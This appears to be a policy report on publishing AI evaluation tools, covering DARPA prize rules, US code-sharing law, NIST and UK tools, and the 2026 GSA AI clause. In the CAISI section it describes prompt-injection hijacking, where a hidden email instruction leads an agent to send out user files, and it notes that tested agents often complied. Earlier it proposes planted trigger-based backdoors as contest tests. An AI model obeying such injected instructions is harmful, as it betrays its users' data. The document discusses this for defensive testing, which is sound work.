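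Many of the finalists also had their own reasons to publish. Zhang and colleagues classify three teams as academic and a fourth as mixed, and researchers build their careers on published work. Trail of Bits (2024) wrote of its "deep-rooted open-source ethos" when it won its small-business prize. As with GARD's testbed, companies that planned to sell a closed product may not have applied.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were strong candidates, but the rules barred them from competing because they were DARPA's partners, regardless of their views on open source. The exemption for existing code and commercial products probably made the open-source requirement less of a deterrent, because a firm could enter without releasing its most valuable older work.

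DARPA did not run a similar contest without the publication requirement, so there is no comparison group. The three small-business winners that missed the final cannot serve as one, because they entered under the same rules and hoped to reach the stage where the requirement applied.

A future contest could directly measure how much the publication requirement deters teams. It could announce at the start that finalists may choose between $2 million with publication and $1 million without it. If strong teams took the smaller prize, DARPA would learn roughly how much money they would give up to avoid publishing. The option might also attract firms that would otherwise stay away, but the best system might remain closed.

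### A contest for AI evaluation tools

An agency that wanted a public evaluation harness could copy most of DARPA's licence terms. It could make publication a condition of the prize, name model weights explicitly, collect a working copy before announcing the winners and keep its own power to publish the code. It would not have to buy data rights or negotiate an SBIR licence.

The exemption for older code and commercial products would need to be narrower. Most of the finalists' systems relied on commercial language models, and an outsider cannot repeat a run exactly once the vendor withdraws the model. An evaluation harness could have the same problem if it uses a commercial model as the grader that decides whether an answer is safe. The agency could require each entry to work with at least one grader whose weights are public. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues propose that security contests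 have a separate track for open models.

Planted faults would also work for AI evaluation, at least in part. The organizers could train an assistant to give dangerous advice only when a question mentions a particular engine, then see which tools find the fault. They would publish the fault only after the contest, so that entrants could not tailor their tools to it.

False alarms would need a penalty, because a tool that flagged every answer as dangerous would catch every planted fault. DARPA multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost about 6%, and at 20% it would have lost 41%. Theori lost 16.3 points to these deductions. Without them, it would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

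Judging a contest for evaluation tools would be harder than judging the security contest, where a crash is usually obvious. Even in the security contest, automatic checks were unreliable for repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent running a model from early 2025. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic check. A contest for evaluation tools would need a budget for expert judges, particularly to assess failures that the organizers had not planted.

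The agency should also hold back part of the money. For example, it could pay $1.5 million of a $2 million prize when the team publishes its harness, and the rest when an unrelated laboratory has installed the harness on its own computers and reproduced a set of scores. DARPA's $1.4 million for integration had a similar purpose, but it was an extra offered after the final, so a team could ignore it and keep everything it had won.

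Prizes suit some tools better than others. Roughly 30 of the AIxCC teams received no prize money, so entrants carried much of the financial risk that the government would have carried under a contract. That is tolerable when many teams can work on the same public problem. A prize would be a poor way to get a monitor for one agency's classified network, because few firms could see the system they were supposed to protect and nobody could publish the result.

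## Civilian code-sharing rules, NIST's tools and the UK's Inspect

DARPA could make publication a condition of its prize because no team had to enter the contest. Most government software comes from ordinary contracts or from agencies' own employees, and since 2011 Congress and the White House have tried several times to make agencies share it. Some of their rules require agencies to share code with each other but not with the public. That saves taxpayers money, but a university researcher who wants to rerun an AI test needs the agency to publish the code.

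### Congress orders the publication of OZONE

Contractors for the National Security Agency (NSA) developed the OZONE Widget Framework around 2009. It is a web application in which users arrange small programs, called widgets, on one screen. An analyst might put a map next to a list of reports.

Risacher (2016), who worked for the Defense Department's chief information officer, recalls in *Ozone and the Government Open Source Software (GOSS) Advisory Board* how the code became public. The NSA at first gave other agencies only compiled copies, which they could run but not easily change. Around 2010 Risacher persuaded it to share the source code with any federal agency. He would have preferred to publish the code, but the NSA and other agencies would accept only sharing within government.

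Congress went further on 31 December 2011. Section 924 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 2223a*, required the chief information officer to publish the source code, a developer's toolkit and the interface specifications on the public internet. The officer also had to set up a way for companies and individuals to contribute improvements. The section lists no exemptions.

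The department complied, but it took about a year. Officials had to review the code, remove modules that belonged to other companies, choose a licence and write an agreement for outside contributors. Route Fifty's *A trip through the Ozone* (2014) reported that the code was on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, and that Army intelligence, the Coast Guard and the Defense Information Systems Agency had adopted the program. Publication doesn't fully explain this adoption, since agencies could already get the code from the NSA.

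Maintenance was harder. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had set aside money for the NSA's team to work on other agencies' requests, but the money ran out in fiscal year 2016. At about the same time, the NSA switched to a newer version and announced that it would stop maintaining the old one, which more than 50 defense programs relied on. The NSA then handed both versions to its contractor, Next Century, and the defense users arranged to pool their money at a Navy center. Risacher still thought that five good years was "a pretty good run". Five years of updates would probably be enough for an AI evaluation harness, but Congress would have to fund them as well as order the harness published.

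### The 2016 policy and its 20% target

The OZONE order covered one program, but the Federal Source Code Policy, which the White House budget office issued in 2016, covered new custom-developed code across most of the government. According to *Building and Buying Custom Software*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, an agency first had to look for existing federal software, then for a commercial product, and only then pay for custom code. If it paid for custom code, it had to obtain enough rights for other agencies to reuse the code.

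The policy had a separate rule for publishing code. Under a three-year pilot, each agency had to release at least 20% of its new custom code as open source every year.

The policy exempted national security systems. An agency's chief information officer could also withhold code if sharing it would break another law or endanger privacy, computer systems or the agency's mission. EPA's *Open Source Software* (2020), a contract clause that carries out the policy, also allows an exemption whenever the chief information officer believes it is in the national interest. An official who did not want to share a monitoring tool could easily have used one of these exceptions to justify withholding it.

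The 20% target measured how much code an agency published, regardless of its value. Suppose an agency wrote 100,000 lines of code in a year, including 10,000 for an evaluation harness and 30,000 for web page templates. It could meet the target by publishing 20,000 lines of templates and keep the whole harness private.

Some agencies missed even this target. A later law required the Defense Department to join the pilot, but GAO found in *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Program for Piloting Open Source Software* (2019) that the department had not fully done so.

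### The SHARE IT Act

Congress put the reuse half of the policy into law with the SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. According to Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law*, the sponsors wanted agencies to stop paying for the same program twice, and pointed to the $12 billion a year that agencies spend on software, including commercial products.

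The Department of Health and Human Services website *Enabling Reuse of Federal Source Code* quotes a summary of the bill. The bill requires agencies to own their custom code, store it in at least one public or private repository, and give federal employees access to it. Their contracts must secure enough rights for the whole government to use and modify the code. The word "own" is surprising, because contractors usually keep the copyright. Unlimited rights would serve the purpose just as well.

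The act covers noncommercial software that the government paid for entirely, according to Morrison & Foerster's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code*. A harness with mixed funding therefore falls outside it. GovFresh's *SHARE IT Act* lists five exemptions:

- classified code
- code for national security systems
- code from intelligence agencies
- code whose disclosure would violate another law or regulation
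- code whose disclosure would put individual privacy at risk

The exemption for other laws probably protects SBIR-funded tools, since an agency has only restricted rights in them for 20 years.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs pays a firm to write a harness that checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. A programmer at the Indian Health Service should be able to get the source code and adapt it. A university pharmacologist should be able to find the harness in a public list, because agencies must publish metadata describing each program, but the act does not entitle her to the code. She could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. That law would cover contractors' code, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, but it has its own exemption for trade secrets.

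The listing still helps her, because she at least knows that the harness exists and which office to ask about it. Under the older rules, she might never have learned of it.

Agencies had to publish this metadata by 21 July 2025, and the federal chief information officer had to release a government-wide framework by December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs*. By 2026 HHS was offering tools that generate the metadata automatically and combine it into an index for each agency, though its website was still labelled a work in progress. The website also describes two reports for Congress, one listing the exempted software with reasons and one from GAO's head assessing how well the act is working. These reports would be the best evidence of compliance, but neither seems to be public yet.

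### Opposite defaults at EPA and NASA

Neither the policy nor the act specifies exactly what a contracting officer should put in a contract. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA both say they want software to spread, but their contract rules have opposite defaults.

If the EPA buys a harness that tests a chatbot's advice on pesticides, the agency's clause requires the contractor to deliver the source code, build instructions, user guides and automated test suites, and to use an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The government has unlimited rights in all code the contractor supplies, unless the contract expressly says otherwise. The same terms apply to subcontractors who write custom code.

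This avoids most arguments over who paid for which subroutine, and CMS recommends similar wording for that reason. But a firm that brings its own scoring routine to the job must exclude the routine before signing. Otherwise, it may give the government unlimited rights in code it wrote years earlier with its own money.

The EPA clause also forbids the contractor from reselling the code without written consent. Once the EPA has published the harness under the MIT licence, any other company may sell copies, so the firm that wrote the harness could be the only one that needs permission. A small firm might reasonably ask the EPA to drop the paragraph on resale.

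NASA's contractors need written permission to publish software they first produce under a contract, or to claim copyright in it. NASA's *Contractor's release, publication, and use of data* says the intent is to spread the software as quickly as possible. Controlling the release lets NASA ask what the contractor plans to do with the code. NASA may give permission if the contractor will add the code to a commercial product or an open-source project, if the contractor has contributed substantially to the cost, or if the agency's intellectual property lawyers agree.

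NASA attaches conditions to its permission. If the contractor promises to add a harness to an open-source project, the contract must set a reasonable deadline. It must also let the government obtain the right to distribute the code, or even the copyright, if the contractor abandons it. These conditions deal with the problem Wheeler identified in the ordinary civilian clause, where an agency that lets a contractor claim copyright can lose its own power to publish.

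The EPA's default seems better for an AI safety tool, because outsiders don't have to wait for a contractor to ask permission and an official to answer. NASA's approach makes more sense for code that needs a company to turn it into a product, such as a monitor that agencies will run for years. Both texts are based on the older FAR wording, so officials should check them against the revised Part 27 before copying them.

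### Code that federal employees write

An agency can avoid negotiating with a contractor by having its own employees write the tool. US copyright law does not protect work that federal employees produce as part of their official duties. Copyright is meant to give authors a financial reason to create, and taxpayers already pay federal programmers' salaries.

The lack of copyright lets anyone who has a copy of the code use, change or sell it in the United States, but it does not oblige the agency to give anyone a copy. *Government best practices*, an informal guide for federal programmers, even says that such code is not in the public domain until the agency releases it. A lawyer might object that the code never had US copyright, but someone without a copy can't use it either way.

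Copyright can still apply abroad, so 18F, a software team in the General Services Administration, waived its rights worldwide. Its *Open source policy* also made publication the default for everything its employees or contractors wrote, with exceptions only for code that the government had no right to release or that another law restricted.

Few government software programs are written entirely by government employees. If seven contractors have contributed to a program, the guide says, the agency must get a copyright release from each of them, check export rules and choose a licence. It concludes that releasing government software is neither easy nor fast.

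Dioptra, a public testbed from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how attacks affect an AI model. For example, a laboratory could alter some of the pictures used to train its vehicle classifier and record how many more vehicles the classifier then mislabels. According to the notice in Dioptra's source files, both NIST employees and contractors wrote the code, and the contractors licensed or assigned their copyright to NIST. Because contractors wrote part of the code, the employees' lack of copyright would not have been enough to make the whole program public. NIST releases whatever rights it holds under a licence that requires users to give credit.

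Publishing Dioptra did not require anyone to reveal a secret model. A company can run it on its own computers and keep both the model and the results to itself.

### What CAISI publishes

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work appeared under one of its earlier names.

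One of its public tools tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An email might tell the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. Researchers at ETH Zurich had already published a test for this, called AgentDojo. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) describes how the institute copied the code, fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and added new ones. The new tasks include attempts to steal large amounts of data and to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The record lists three authors, all NIST staff.

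In its tests, the institute could often make an agent follow the malicious instructions. NIST says it published its improvements to support further research. ETH Zurich added most of the bug fixes and the data theft tasks to the original AgentDojo, and the UK AI Security Institute added the American version to its public collection, according to the UK institute's *AgentDojo*. Three organizations in three countries could therefore improve the same test without negotiating a contract for each change.

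CAISI also publishes guidance and some results. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes advice on the statistics of AI evaluation, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Those models' weights are public, so CAISI didn't need their makers' cooperation.

### What stays inside CAISI

Much less is public about CAISI's work with American companies. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes these as a renegotiated deal.

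By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part.

The texts of these agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may review a report before publication, how long CAISI must keep results confidential, or who owns a test that the two sides write together. The government has occasionally published results for American models, including a joint evaluation with the UK before one model's release. In another case, NIST (2025) instead directed readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts about security improvements that had resulted from CAISI's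 tests.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and a detailed account of how a model without safeguards helped design a weapon could be dangerous. Published test questions can also end up in training data. These reasons apply no matter who wrote the test or paid for it, so they would remain even if the government bought wider data rights.

They are weaker reasons for withholding the general terms. CAISI could publish a standard agreement with the company's name and technical details removed. It could also report how many evaluations it has finished, in which areas, and how often a company changed its model as a result. Researchers still could not reproduce a score, but they could see what the companies had allowed the government to say.

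Better technology might reduce the conflict. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for secure computing across organizations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. In principle, such software could let a laboratory run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material, though outsiders would still have to trust that the questions were good.

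### Inspect

CAISI's hijacking test runs on Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models and agents. The British government's AI Security Institute released it in May 2024, when the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. A user supplies the test items, chooses a model and a scoring method, and gets detailed logs of every run. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used Inspect for the medicine test, its staff would write the questions and the rules for what counts as a dangerous answer, and Inspect would run the test and score the answers.

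Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, earlier founded the company behind RStudio, a popular free program for statistics. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, he says he wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies a common technical foundation. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

Under British law, unlike American law, the Crown owns the copyright in work that civil servants produce in their jobs, so the institute had to license Inspect for others to use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the record of a May 2026 release, lists the institute as author and the licence as MIT. Outside contributors probably keep the copyright in their own additions and license them on the same terms, as is usual in such projects. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that the institute chose open source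 to build trust and encourage participation.

Several organizations now depend on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried it for three months and then abandoned its own framework, saying Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another evaluation group, built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect. The institute says other governments have adopted it too, and CAISI's public code is an example.

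Armory, the testbed from DARPA's GARD program, has the same licence as Inspect but attracted little outside help, so the licence can't explain Inspect's larger community. Timing probably helped, because Inspect appeared when many organizations suddenly needed to test language models, whereas Armory began with attacks on image classifiers. The institute also used Inspect every day for its own work, so outsiders could expect it to keep fixing the software.

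The institute has made Inspect public, but not all of its work. Because a public harness can run private questions, the institute can share the program and still withhold a dangerous biology test. It has published more than 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection, and its playbook explains how to isolate untrusted code and manage large computers. But the playbook links to the institute's code only "where it exists" in public form.

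### The European AI Office buys private tests

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is buying much of its testing from contractors. Its 2025 tender was worth €9.08 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The sixth covers software and cloud support to test AI agents.

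Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tender notice, contractors for the five risk lots must develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into the office's framework. The winning group for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, led by the research organization FAR.AI, will work with the office for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio (2026), will contribute its existing virology test and write new ones. SecureBio had earlier won a CAISI contract for biological evaluations, so the American center also buys some of its tests from contractors.

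The notice does not specify who will own the new tools. Law Insider's *Common use of Ownership of the results Clause in Contracts* reproduces wording from other EU contracts that gives the Union full ownership of the results and lets it publish them "as it sees fit". If the AI Office used similar terms, it would have stronger rights than the US government gets with unlimited rights. It could still keep every test secret, which an enforcement agency has an obvious reason to do.

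### Does in-house authorship explain the openness?

Who wrote each tool turns out to be a poor guide to whether the public can have it.

| Tool | Who wrote it | Public? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OZONE | NSA contractors | Yes | Congress ordered it |
| Dioptra | NIST employees and contractors | Yes | NIST wanted it public and obtained the rights |
| AgentDojo-Inspect | NIST employees, from a Swiss university's code | Yes | NIST wanted outside research |
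| CAISI's tests of unreleased models | Unclear; probably employees and some contractors | Mostly not | Company secrets and security |
| Inspect | UK institute and outside contributors | Yes | The institute wanted wide use |
| European AI Office's new tests | Contractors | No | The office asked for private tests |

Contractors wrote OZONE, which is public, and are writing the European tests, which will not be. An agency that writes a tool in-house avoids a contractor's veto and negotiations over data rights, but it still has to want to publish. That wish may also affect who writes the tool, since an institute that plans an open project is likely to hire people like Allaire, who have run one before.

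The SHARE IT Act's inventories might eventually provide better evidence. If they recorded who wrote each program and whether the code was public, a researcher could compare how often employees' and contractors' code was made public within the same agency, where the officials and their attitudes to secrecy are similar. The comparison would have to exclude programs that the agency could not lawfully publish.

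In-house work is also expensive. The UK institute spent two years building the system around Inspect. If an agency employed five engineers to build and maintain a harness, at $250,000 each a year, it would spend $3.75 million over three years. A contractor might build the harness for $1.5 million and charge $200,000 for each later round of changes. On these invented figures, the contractor is cheaper if the agency needs 11 rounds or fewer in three years. Inspect's version numbers suggest more than 200 releases in its first two years, about two a week, and no agency could negotiate a contract change for each of those. For a test that needs updating only once a year, the contractor would be cheaper.

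Federal employees can't always share code quickly either. According to the guide for federal programmers, most of them may not send a change directly to an outside open-source project without the same review as a full release. NIST evidently completed this process for AgentDojo, but an agency without an established process might take longer to approve a bug fix than the programmer took to write it.

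The government can also close a team that maintains shared code, as the General Services Administration did with 18F in 2025. Anyone may still use the code 18F published, but an agency that relied on its programmers has to pay someone else to maintain it.

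## The 2026 federal clause for buying AI and the limits of commercial licences

Many agencies buy AI testing tools that banks and hospitals already use, instead of writing their own or paying someone to develop them. The seller's licence limits how far an agency can share the tool. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, issued a clause that overrides parts of these licences for products built on language models.

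Federal policy is to buy commercial software on the terms the seller offers the public, as long as those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the agency's needs. The DFARS funding test does not apply to this software, so it doesn't matter who paid to develop each part. Software with small changes may still be exempt from the test, because the DFARS definition of commercial software includes programs that need only minor modification to meet the government's requirements.

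### What a seller's licence can forbid

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs pays $60,000 a year for a monitor that reads a medical chatbot's answers and flags the dangerous ones. The vendor runs the monitor on its own servers, so the department never receives a copy. Under the licence, only the department's employees may log in, nobody may copy or reverse engineer the software, and the department may not disclose performance tests without the vendor's consent. Software companies commonly use terms like these.

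The department's pharmacists give the monitor 1,000 answers they know are dangerous, and it misses 140 of them. The department can cancel its subscription, but it may need the vendor's permission to publish the 14% miss rate, or even to show it to the Indian Health Service, which is thinking of buying the same product. A university could buy its own subscription and repeat the test, but the same ban would stop it from publishing the results.

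Programmers call a ban on publishing test results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published database comparison in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. Sellers have a reasonable argument for such bans, since a rival can configure a product badly or test an old version, then advertise the result.

The bans also bias the published evidence. If five monitors miss 2%, 5%, 9%, 14% and 20% of dangerous answers, the average is 10%. If only the two best vendors consent to publication, readers will see an average of 3.5%. Both published figures are correct, but a buyer who relies on them will think the average miss rate is about a third of what it is.

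A licence could instead let testers publish their results if they disclose the version tested, the settings and enough of the test items for others to repeat the test. The vendor could then expose a rigged test by rerunning it. An agency can ask for this term before it signs, but a vendor has little reason to rewrite its standard licence for one $60,000 customer. GSA has more bargaining power because many agencies buy through its contracts.

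### Three versions of the clause

The clause is 552.239-7001 in the GSAR, GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA originally planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large collection of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial products and services.

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's own policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that industry criticized the draft immediately and that GSA removed both provisions from the next version.

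GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), left open whether a deviation, formal rulemaking or both would follow. GSA chose to start with a class deviation. It released the final text at the end of September, with an effective date of 19 October, according to K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 13 October alert from the law firm Wiley, lists many of the changes.

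| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those for products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Contractor's own material | Not counted as custom work | Contractor expressly keeps pre-existing material | Definition also covers material developed independently of the contract |
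| Model outputs | Government owns them | Government owns them, even if they draw on the contractor's material | Definition leaves out the contractor's underlying material and other companies' proprietary data |
| Foreign components | Banned | Incidental ones allowed if they create no risk of foreign control | Contractor need not pass foreign-control terms on to fully open models or open-source components |
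| Government tests of the model | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Same, but the government must reveal the benchmark if it penalizes a contractor for bias | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Suspending a model | Until performance issues are resolved | Same | At any time |

The narrower scope leaves out some AI safety tools. A program that only counts how often an image classifier mislabels vehicles contains no language model, so the seller's licence would still govern it. The clause would normally cover a harness that uses a language model to grade answers, if an agency bought it and ran its own data through it.

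An agency could also hire a firm to test a chatbot and receive only a report. If the firm used a language model solely on its internal systems, the final clause would automatically drop out of the contract, as Wiley describes, although a contracting officer may be able to identify such a tool as covered. Unless the officer did so, the agency would have to rely on the contract's ordinary data rights terms to get the harness or publish the report.

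### Ownership of data, outputs and custom work

Under both drafts, the government owned "Government Data", meaning what an agency puts into a model and what comes out. It also owned "custom developments". In the March text, these were modifications, configurations and enhancements that a contractor made specifically for the government, including a model it trained further for an agency. The contractor kept the underlying system and the base model.

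The June draft kept the same basic arrangement. Jenner & Block note that the contractor had to assign custom developments to the government as soon as it created them. Will describes the changes made after June and mentions none to these ownership rules, so the final clause probably keeps them, but an agency should check the ownership paragraph in its own contract before relying on this.

Government ownership restricts the contractor more than unlimited rights do, since unlimited rights leave the contractor free to sell the program to others. Under the March draft, the contractor had to reserve custom developments for the government's exclusive use, treat them as confidential, and get written permission before using them for anyone else. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that merely connecting a commercial language model to a government data source might create a custom development.

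Contractors worried most about losing material they already owned. The June definition of outputs covered everything a model generated under the contract, "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". Background data is the contractor's own proprietary content and other intellectual property. Suppose a vendor owns a reference guide to drug interactions and its chatbot copies a page from it into an answer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of firms that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such an answer could transfer the vendor's property to the government without payment.

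The coalition also pointed out that the June definition protected only material that existed before the contract. If the vendor wrote a second guide with its own money a year later, it would be unclear who owned it. The final clause addresses both complaints. It defines background data to include material that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract, and outputs no longer include the underlying background data.

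### Giving test results to another agency

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs orders a medical chatbot through a GSA contract that contains the final clause. The department asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about combining medicines, and its pharmacists judge 60 of the answers dangerous. The department wants to send the questions, the answers and the pharmacists' judgments to the Indian Health Service, but the vendor's licence forbids customers to disclose benchmark results.

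The department has a strong case for sharing the questions, answers and scores. It wrote the questions, and the answers are model outputs. The March draft also counted the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as Government Data. If the final clause keeps the ownership rule, the government will own nearly all of this material. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, not just the agency that placed the order, so the Indian Health Service would be part of the Government that owns it.

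The vendor could reply that the clause gives the government a right to test the model but not to disclose the results. The final wording that Will quotes lets the government conduct "automated assessments" of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The March draft added only that the government might give the results to the contractor to help it fix problems. On this view, the licence's ban on disclosure still applies because it does not conflict with the clause.

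The department has the better argument for sharing within government. According to Wiley, the final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements. A ban on sharing one agency's data with another conflicts with the government's ownership of that data. The same reasoning supports publication, but a cautious lawyer would want more explicit permission. A sentence in the order allowing the agency to disclose its test results to anyone would settle the matter before the test begins.

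Some parts of the package need more care. If an answer reproduces a page of the vendor's drug guide, the page may be background data, so the department should cut it or describe it instead. Response times and token counts (measures of how much text the model processed) may fall outside the definition of outputs, which excludes technical system-level information. The March draft also barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it. So the department might be allowed to share its own finding that 6% of answers were dangerous, but not the vendor's internal report on why.

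A new definition limits what the vendor can do with records of the test. "Government usage context" means records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, a count showing 10,000 questions in one week about nerve gas treatments could reveal that an agency was preparing for an attack. The definition also covers records that reveal something only when combined.

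The Indian Health Service should also check that it is buying the version that the department tested. Under the final clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. But a contractor might not notice that an update had made advice on one pair of medicines worse, so the Indian Health Service should rerun at least some of the questions. This takes little work if the department sends the test items along with the score.

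### Publishing a monitor that a vendor adapted

Suppose the department pays a vendor $200,000 to adapt its commercial monitor, which uses a language model to flag dangerous medical advice. The vendor writes 300 rules about medicines that veterans often take, fine-tunes the model on 5,000 answers marked by pharmacists, and writes code to connect the monitor to the chatbot. The department wants to publish the result so that other hospitals can use it.

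If the final clause kept the drafts' ownership terms, the department can publish the rules and the connecting code because they are custom developments. The vendor keeps the original monitor and its base model. A hospital that downloaded the published parts would still need to buy the vendor's product or write a substitute to run them.

Ownership of the fine-tuned model is harder to divide, as it is under the defense rules. Unless the vendor saved its changes in a separate file, the weights would contain both a government-owned customization and a privately owned base model. The March draft reserved "customized or enhanced models" for the government's exclusive use, but that does not clearly allow the government to publicly release a model that contains the vendor's original work. The department and the vendor should agree on this before training starts.

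The department must also make sure it gets a copy. Under the March draft, the contractor had to delete all custom developments from its systems when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. The draft required tools for exporting government data and content, but a fine-tuned model running on the contractor's servers might not count as either. If the department forgot to order the files, the contractor could comply with the contract by deleting the only copy of a tool the government owned.

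Exclusive ownership can hinder sharing in another way. Suppose that while adapting the monitor for the department, the vendor finds that it misses warnings written in abbreviations and fixes the fault. A hospital using the standard product needs the same fix, but if the fix is a custom development, the vendor needs written permission to supply it. Both drafts also stopped contractors from using government data to improve their models for other customers. This protects patients' records, but it may also prevent vendors from using evidence of a dangerous failure to make the product safer for everyone.

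Under the March draft, a contracting officer could solve much of this problem by giving written permission for wider use. For the adapted monitor, the officer could let the vendor release the rules and connecting code under the MIT licence and add general fixes to its standard product. An agency that plans to publish its custom work has no reason to pay to keep it exclusive, and the vendor would have a reason to charge less than $200,000 because it could sell the improved product to others.

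### Open-source components

The March ban on foreign AI components could have hindered the sharing of AI safety tools between countries. In its spring comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) objected that even American companies rely on open-source components from international communities. Read literally, the ban might have prevented a vendor from using Inspect, which the British government publishes, or the Swiss version of AgentDojo.

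The June draft allowed incidental open-source components and published research from abroad if they created no risk of foreign control. But the contractor would still have had to pass parts of the clause down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would have reached developers and operators with no direct contract with the government. A university that put a model online could hardly accept contract duties from a customer it didn't know about.

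The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open technology. A fully open model has architecture, parameters, code and datasets that the public can inspect. An open component is free software that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. An open-weight model has public parameters but not public training code or data. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms on to the makers of fully open models or open components. This exception does not cover open-weight models.

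This could affect the choice of grader, because most well-known downloadable models are only open-weight. The makers of these models will often have no duties under the final clause anyway, because it defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and also handles government data. If a vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's maker never handles the data. But the vendor must still comply with the clause, so it might avoid a foreign open-weight grader even if outside researchers could use that grader to reproduce the scores.

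### Objections and GSA's answers

In a notice to schedule contractors, GSA (2026) said it would consider relevant comments on the March draft but did not plan to issue a formal response. It also did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the draft with the final text. Readers therefore have to infer most of its answers from what it changed.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, including one from the data analysis company Palantir asking GSA to withdraw it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir argued GSA had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that a company offering a platform could not control other companies' models. GSA kept the clause, and the main contractor is still responsible for carrying it out. The contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors,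 where the June draft required only due diligence.

The chipmaker Nvidia objected that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never received government data. It pointed to a July letter in which more than 230 companies argued that outsiders cannot always detect failures in closed models. GSA largely accepted the point about data, so the duties pass down the supply chain only to firms that handle government data. Nvidia's argument also supports independent testing, because researchers can examine a downloaded model without asking its maker for access.

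Contractors' groups got part of what they wanted. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection of contractors' intellectual property. But PSC (2026) also asked GSA to narrow the government's ownership further and phase in the requirements. The final clause protects more background material, but GSA made it mandatory only about three weeks after releasing the text. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted a wider exception for commercial products with built-in AI. GSA exempted contractors' internal tools, but the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

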